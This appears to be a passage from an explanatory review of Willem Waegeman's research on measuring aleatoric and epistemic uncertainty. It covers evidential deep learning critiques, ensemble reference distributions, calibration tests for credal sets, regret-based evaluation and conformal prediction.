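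Drawing fresh datasets requires knowing the distribution that generates the data, so the main experiment used artificial data. Each case had a single feature *x* between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of a positive outcome was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2π*x*), which varies between 0.5 and 0.9. The curve is simple, but the outcomes are so random that a model needs many cases to learn it. The researchers trained small networks with two hidden layers on sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 cases, and built the reference from 100 retrained models. They tested inner and outer losses, each with and without a regularisation term. They also examined the networks for *x* between 0.5 and 1, where there were no training data.

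The outer loss produced very narrow forecasts without the penalty, as the theory predicts. Adding the penalty widened them, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no data. The inner loss gave wider forecasts in the run shown, but another run on the same data could look very different. Varying λ across five positive values, from 0.001 to 0.5, made little difference to the distance from the reference.

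In a second experiment, the team trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 cases for up to 15,000 passes through the data, varying only the starting weights. Under the unpenalised outer loss, the Beta parameters were still growing when training ended, so the reported certainty depended partly on when training stopped. Under the inner loss, the parameters varied widely from one network to another. The penalty reduced both problems. Another experiment, on predicting numbers, gave consistent results.

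The paper also analyses the penalty mathematically, but its theorem is fairly weak. It guarantees only that the forecast differs from the reference for some λ and some input, so it does not rule out that a well-chosen λ could work. The idea behind the proof is more informative. Choosing λ amounts to fixing a total "uncertainty budget" for the training cases, so the data influence how the network divides the uncertainty but not the total.

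Jürgens and colleagues listed 16 published methods and sorted them by type of loss, but their experiments tested the basic losses rather than each system with all its refinements. The evidence is strongest against interpreting the methods' outputs as amounts of uncertainty. It is less informative about how well the methods perform on large image or text datasets.

### How much the defence answers

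Evidential methods often do well in practice, particularly at detecting inputs unlike the training data. Jürgens and colleagues accept this. Their explanation is that detection requires only that unfamiliar inputs receive higher scores than familiar ones, and a score can rank inputs well even if its size is meaningless. A hospital that wants to send the most doubtful 5 percent of scans to a specialist needs only the ranking. It would also need the size to judge whether the uncertainty about one scan is low enough to skip the specialist, or whether more training data would help.

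Experiments by Shen and colleagues support this division. On real data, the epistemic uncertainty reported by evidential networks stayed almost constant as the training set grew, even as their accuracy improved. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, lower values of λ consistently made the networks better at detecting unfamiliar images. Developers can therefore improve detection by choosing the λ that makes the networks report the greatest certainty on familiar images. Shen and colleagues concluded that these networks are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs.

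*Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, May 2026) offers a more ambitious defence. It interprets the evidence as imaginary counts in a generalised form of Bayesian updating and derives the loss from that. This version scored 92.6 at telling CIFAR-10 photos from pictures of house numbers, against 85.0 for the best earlier evidential method, although its results varied considerably between runs (a standard deviation of 6.0). The theory gives the networks' uncertainty figure a clearer meaning, but Liu and colleagues give up the disputed claim that it measures what the model has yet to learn. They say it measures "distributional" uncertainty, the spread of the forecast for a fixed model, and leaves out uncertainty about the model itself. They also accept that this quantity does not vanish with unlimited data.

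Ranking can fail too. In *Decoupling Is Not Identification*, Wang (2026) trained small transformers on *Moby-Dick* to predict the next character from the previous eight. Wang counted how often each eight-character string occurred in the training text and compared the counts with the networks' reported evidence. Under standard evidential training, the correlation was 0.001 after Wang controlled for the confidence of the prediction. The networks were also no better than chance at recognising strings they had never seen. Such strings are mostly ordinary English, so this task is much harder than telling house numbers from photos of animals and vehicles.

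Wang then gave the networks the counts as an additional training target, withholding them for 20 percent of the strings. On those strings, the correlation rose to 0.201. In pairs of equally confident predictions, the network assigned more evidence to the more frequent string 82 percent of the time. On average, the estimated counts were still less accurate than a constant guess. The evidence score was also a bad guide to which predictions to trust. When Wang kept the predictions with the lowest uncertainty and averaged over all cut-offs, the error rate was 51.5 percent with the evidence score and 28.3 percent with the ordinary entropy of the forecast. A string can be common in the book and still have many possible continuations. The study covers one novel and very small models, but it supports the 2023 argument that a network cannot learn what its evidence should mean from outcomes alone.

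Other work from 2026 mostly accepts the criticism but differs on how to respond. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of search results from users' clicks, keeps evidential learning as a practical approximation and uses a penalty and early stopping to preserve some spread. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) also keeps the Dirichlet output but derives the training objective from possibility theory, an alternative to probability for representing a lack of knowledge. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) considers evidential learning unsuitable for properly measuring epistemic uncertainty. It proposes "epistemic calibration", a way to check whether the uncertainty a second-order model reports matches its actual lack of knowledge.

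## How does he think uncertainty estimates should be tested and used?

Waegeman later extended his criticism from evidential deep learning to the other ways of estimating epistemic uncertainty. In a May 2025 position paper, revised in February 2026, he, Sebastián Jiménez and Mira Jürgens call the common methods for separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty "fundamentally incomplete". They argue that these methods count some of a model's own error as noise and overlook much of the variation between retrained models. In related papers, Waegeman has looked for better tests of such methods.

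### How a model's error becomes "noise"

Consider a network that predicts a number, such as the length of a taxi ride. A common design has two outputs for each case *x*: a mean *f̂*(*x*) and a variance *σ̂*²(*x*), which serves as the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. If the actual outcome is *y*, the training loss is

(*y* − *f̂*(*x*))² / (2*σ̂*²(*x*)) + ½ log *σ̂*²(*x*).

The average loss is lowest when the variance equals the average squared miss. But a miss has two sources, the randomness of the outcome and the error in the predicted mean. The network therefore learns, on average,

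*σ̂*²(*x*) = *σ*²(*x*) + (*f*(*x*) − *f̂*(*x*))²,

where *f* is the true mean and *σ*² the true noise variance. If the noise variance is 0.01 and the mean is off by 0.3, the learned variance is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, ten times the true value. A user would conclude that the outcome is mostly random, although a better model could remove nine tenths of the supposed noise.

An ensemble doesn't expose such an error if all its members make it, because they then agree. Bias is the part of the error that remains after averaging over many retrained models. It can come from a model that is too simple or from regularisation such as early stopping or weight decay. Regularisation makes a network less sensitive to random variation in its training data, so retrained models disagree less while their shared bias grows. A developer can therefore lower the reported epistemic uncertainty by regularising more heavily,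 without learning anything new about the problem.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman showed the effect on artificial data with a single input. On one side of the input range the true curve was complicated and the noise was low, and on the other the noise was high. The networks fit the complicated part poorly, and their noise estimates there included the resulting error. When the training set grew from 50 to 500 cases, the estimated epistemic uncertainty shrank but the overestimate of the noise remained. A flexible network would presumably learn the curve with far more data, so the experiment shows a problem of limited samples.

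### What an ensemble leaves out

The members of a deep ensemble normally train on the same dataset and differ only in their random seeds, which set things like the starting weights. The position paper splits the variance of retrained models' predictions into two parts:

total variance = average variance between seeds on one dataset + variance between datasets after averaging over seeds.

Variation between seeds is "procedural" uncertainty, and variation between datasets is "data" uncertainty. An ensemble trained on one dataset can show only the procedural part. To measure both, the team extended the reference distribution from their earlier work to cover new datasets and seeds.

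They compared an ensemble of 10 networks with a reference ensemble of 200, trained on 20 datasets with 10 initialisations each. They also ran a test on New York taxi trips, splitting 1.2 million training trips into 100 separate parts and training five networks on each. The table gives the average variance that each method reported as epistemic. The bootstrap ensemble trains its members on random subsamples of the data, and Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off parts of one network. The last two methods approximate a Bayesian neural network.

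| Method | Artificial data, 100 cases | Artificial data, 500 cases | Taxi trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.014 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.115 |

The ensembles clearly underestimate the variance. On the taxi data, only about a quarter of the reference variance came from the data part, so leaving that part out did less harm. The paper also states that every method's estimates fell below the reference, but its own averages contradict this. On the artificial data, the two Bayesian approximations gave far higher variance than the reference. The three authors attribute such high values to a failure to learn the underlying function.

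### Testing credal sets

A reference distribution requires hundreds of networks, and most datasets are too small to divide into a hundred parts. Waegeman's group has also developed a less demanding check for credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions that the learner regards as possible. An ensemble of networks produces such a set. If one network gives rain a probability of 60 percent and another gives 80 percent, their weighted averages cover every probability in between. A larger set expresses more epistemic uncertainty. The set is valid if it contains the true distribution for every case.

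Nobody can check validity from ordinary data, because they show only one outcome per case. In *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets*, Mortier, Bengs and colleagues (2023) therefore tested a weaker requirement, that at least one weighted average of the members' predictions is calibrated. Suppose all members put the chance of rain between 60 and 80 percent every day, but it rains on 90 percent of days. No weighted average of those forecasts can be calibrated, so the set can't be valid, and the test can detect this error even though all the members share it.

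The procedure first estimates how much calibration error arises by chance. It repeatedly picks random weights, draws artificial labels from the resulting mixture, and measures the mixture's calibration error on those labels. It then searches for the weights with the smallest calibration error on the real labels. If even that error exceeds nearly all the chance errors (95 percent at the usual significance level), the set fails the test.

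Mortier and his co-authors applied the test to deep ensembles in ten combinations of dataset and network. Nine passed when the test covered only the probability of the predicted class, but only four passed when it covered each class separately. Even a pass may mean little to users, who normally average the members with equal weights. On CIFAR-10 photos, one ensemble's equal-weight average was right 83 percent of the time, with an average gap of 17 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The best-calibrated weights cut the gap to 1.5 points but lowered accuracy to 76 percent.

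*A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025) corrected two weaknesses in the older test. The older test used the same weights for every case, although different networks may be better on different kinds of input. Its random weights also tended to produce mixtures near the middle of the set, which distorted the estimate of chance errors. The new version trains a small network on separate data to choose weights for each case, and estimates the chance errors from that one mixture. In simulations, its false alarm rate was mostly closer to the intended level, though sometimes above it, while the old test was usually too lenient.

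On real images, the new test gave less clear answers. For an ensemble on CIFAR-100, which has photos in 100 classes, the p-value was 1.00 with a calibration measure related to log loss and 0.00 with one based on squared error. The case-by-case weights led to the same conclusion as the simple average in all 24 comparisons.

Calibration is also a much weaker property than validity. If it rains on half of all days, a forecast of 50 percent every day is calibrated, even if a forecaster could have done better by looking at the clouds. A credal set that runs from 0 to 100 percent always passes the test, so the test is informative only together with the size of the set. A failure doesn't show how to enlarge the set, a problem that Jürgens and her co-authors leave to future work.

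### Why the popular tests measure something else

Researchers usually judge epistemic uncertainty estimates by how well they serve another task, such as detecting inputs unlike the training data (out-of-distribution detection) or choosing the cases whose labels would improve the model most (active learning). In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) argue that neither task tests regret, which is what the usual measures of epistemic uncertainty estimate. Regret is the extra expected loss over the best possible prediction, and Waegeman had also used it in his work on multi-label classification.

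For detection, the best possible score is the ratio

*p*_out(*x*) / *p*_in(*x*),

which compares how common an input is outside and inside the training distribution. The labels and the loss function don't enter into it. A strange photo can be easy to classify, and a model can be badly wrong about an ordinary one. In active learning, the best score for choosing a single label is the expected drop in error over all future cases once the model has retrained with it. A label for a case with high regret may be worth little if few other cases resemble it.

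The July 2026 paper proposes testing regret directly. The model abstains on the cases with the highest uncertainty scores, and the researcher measures the average regret on the rest. Averaging over all abstention rates gives a single figure, scaled so that 0 is a perfect ordering and 1 is a random one.

This differs from selective prediction, another common test, which measures the average loss on the remaining cases. Suppose half of all people see a cat in a blurry photo and the model says 50 percent. Its expected squared loss is 0.25, but its regret is zero because nobody could do better. Everyone sees a cat in a second photo, and the model says 70 percent. Here both the loss and the regret are 0.09. To lower its average loss, the model should abstain on the blurry photo, and to lower its average regret it should abstain on the clear one. Paplhám and his co-authors proved that someone who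 wants to limit both should rank cases by

(1 − *λ*) × aleatoric uncertainty + *λ* × epistemic uncertainty,

with *λ* between ½ (only the loss matters) and 1 (only the regret matters).

Calculating regret requires the true probabilities. The team approximated them with datasets in which many people labelled the same image, such as CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 labels for each of 10,000 photos. They ranked 14 methods by each test and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Where the table has two figures, the first is for inputs similar to the training data and the second is for very different inputs.

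| Compared with the ranking by regret | CIFAR-10H | Five specialised image datasets (median) | Guessing ages from faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution detection | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.64 / 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Regret again, with other random seeds | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

With only 14 methods, the individual correlations are imprecise, but the overall pattern is clear. The researchers also used the true regret to choose which examples to label in active learning. On the specialised datasets, this generally worked no better than choosing at random, although it helped with ages. A method that estimated regret perfectly could therefore still fail an active learning test.

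The results also suggest that current methods separate the two kinds of uncertainty poorly. On two datasets where loss and regret ranked the cases differently, the best combination of a method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates was typically only 4 percent (on one dataset) and 9 percent (on the other) closer to the optimum than the better estimate alone.

Regret has one clear advantage over the reference distribution as a yardstick, which is that it includes bias. But few datasets have the repeated labels needed to measure it. Even fifty labels leave a sampling error of up to seven percentage points, and disagreement among people isn't always the randomness that matters. An outcome that happens only once, such as whether a patient survives, can't be relabeled.

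### Does the distinction hold up?

Other critics object to the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty itself. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a counterexample that is equivalent to this case with two coins. All the training data are tosses of a fair coin, but the task is to predict how a second coin, with either two heads or two tails, will land. More tosses of the fair coin never help, while one toss of the second coin shows which kind it is.

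The standard measure of epistemic uncertainty is mutual information, here how much knowing the second coin would reveal about its next toss. This is one bit no matter how large the training set is. But if epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that more training data removes, none of this bit is epistemic. It isn't aleatoric either, because anyone who knew the coin could predict the toss perfectly. Young therefore proposes three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce, and uncertainty that only data from a different source would reduce.

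Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey, which Young cites as a source of the definition, calls epistemic uncertainty reducible "in principle", and tossing the second coin is also a way of collecting data. Young replies that reducibility then depends on which data one can collect, and that in practice active learning systems and common validation tests assume more data of the same kind. That seems right, and the survey's definition holds only if one says which data are available.

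The example is a bigger problem for some of Waegeman's tests. A reference distribution for the two coins would consist of models retrained on the fair coin, and their spread would not be a reliable guide to the second. Calibration tests on data from the same source would also miss the problem. Regret would reveal it, since a forecast of 50 percent for a two-headed coin has a regret of 0.25 under squared loss. But calculating that regret requires tosses of the second coin, which are missing from the data.

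Young's results on ensembles support the position paper. In a version where the second coin is only heavily biased, the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 throughout. The disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, so it depended on how long they had trained.

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues make a broader objection in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024, published at ICML 2025). They argue that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for many different quantities. "Epistemic", for instance, may refer to uncertainty about a model's parameters, the information expected from the next observation, or the fall in uncertainty after unlimited data. These quantities can differ widely.

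Bickford Smith and his co-authors would start from a decision and its loss function. A model's uncertainty is then the lowest expected loss that any action can achieve under the model's predictive distribution. This is the variance for squared loss and the entropy for log loss. The reducible part is the amount by which new data is expected to lower that figure, and it depends on the loss, the learning method and how one gathers the data. They keep all this separate from how well the model predicts real outcomes, and they warn that a model's uncertainty alone does not reliably show that the model can be trusted.

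Waegeman can accept much of this. The 2026 evaluation paper cites the critique and also concludes that researchers must name the decision an estimate should support. The idea that the right answer depends on the loss goes back to his work with Dembczyński. The remaining disagreement is largely about vocabulary. The position paper keeps the old terms and divides epistemic uncertainty into "model" uncertainty (a model class that is too simple, plus bias) and "estimation" uncertainty (data and seeds). Bickford Smith and colleagues would replace the aleatoric-epistemic distinction. They would also treat bias as a matter of performance, since a model's own beliefs can't reveal it. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) offers a compromise that includes a bias term in the risk, alongside variance and entropy terms.

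### Use where safety matters

Safety is a common reason to measure epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning* cites researchers who blamed a car's failure on extremely rare circumstances and stressed the importance of epistemic uncertainty in AI-assisted systems. The position paper is more cautious, accepting current estimates in safety-critical decisions only if users fully understand their limitations and developers acknowledge them. It also makes three recommendations.

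One option is to assess bias separately, using held-out data or expert knowledge. Held-out data will reveal a bias if the model errs in the same direction across a recognisable group, for example if it underestimates every taxi ride at night. If the errors change direction from one case to the next, they look like noise in the held-out data too.

Another option is to treat an epistemic estimate as a lower bound on the uncertainty that one could still remove. A high value is then a reason for caution, but a low value is not evidence of safety. This is a suitable rule of thumb for ensembles, but it is not guaranteed to hold, because the two Bayesian approximations far overshot the reference.

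The paper also advises combining several methods, because they capture different parts of the uncertainty. This helps less if the methods share a bias. In the experiment on artificial data, every method with a low epistemic estimate exaggerated the noise in the same region. The paper doesn't test whether following the three recommendations makes a real system safer.

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee instead of an estimate, but the guarantee ordinarily holds only on average over all cases. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (Javanmardi, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025), which Waegeman co-wrote and which appeared at the UAI conference in August 2026, uses credal sets to extend the guarantee to each individual case. For instance, if a valid credal set puts the probability of answer C at no more than 10 percent, the set {A, B} contains the true answer at least 90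 percent of the time. If the credal set is not assured to be valid, the method needs calibration data with known label probabilities, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity* (Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2025), also co-written by Waegeman, adapts conformal prediction to labels arranged in a hierarchy, where the output can be a whole branch.

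Searches in English and Dutch turned up no public statement by Waegeman on AI alignment, extinction risk or regulation.
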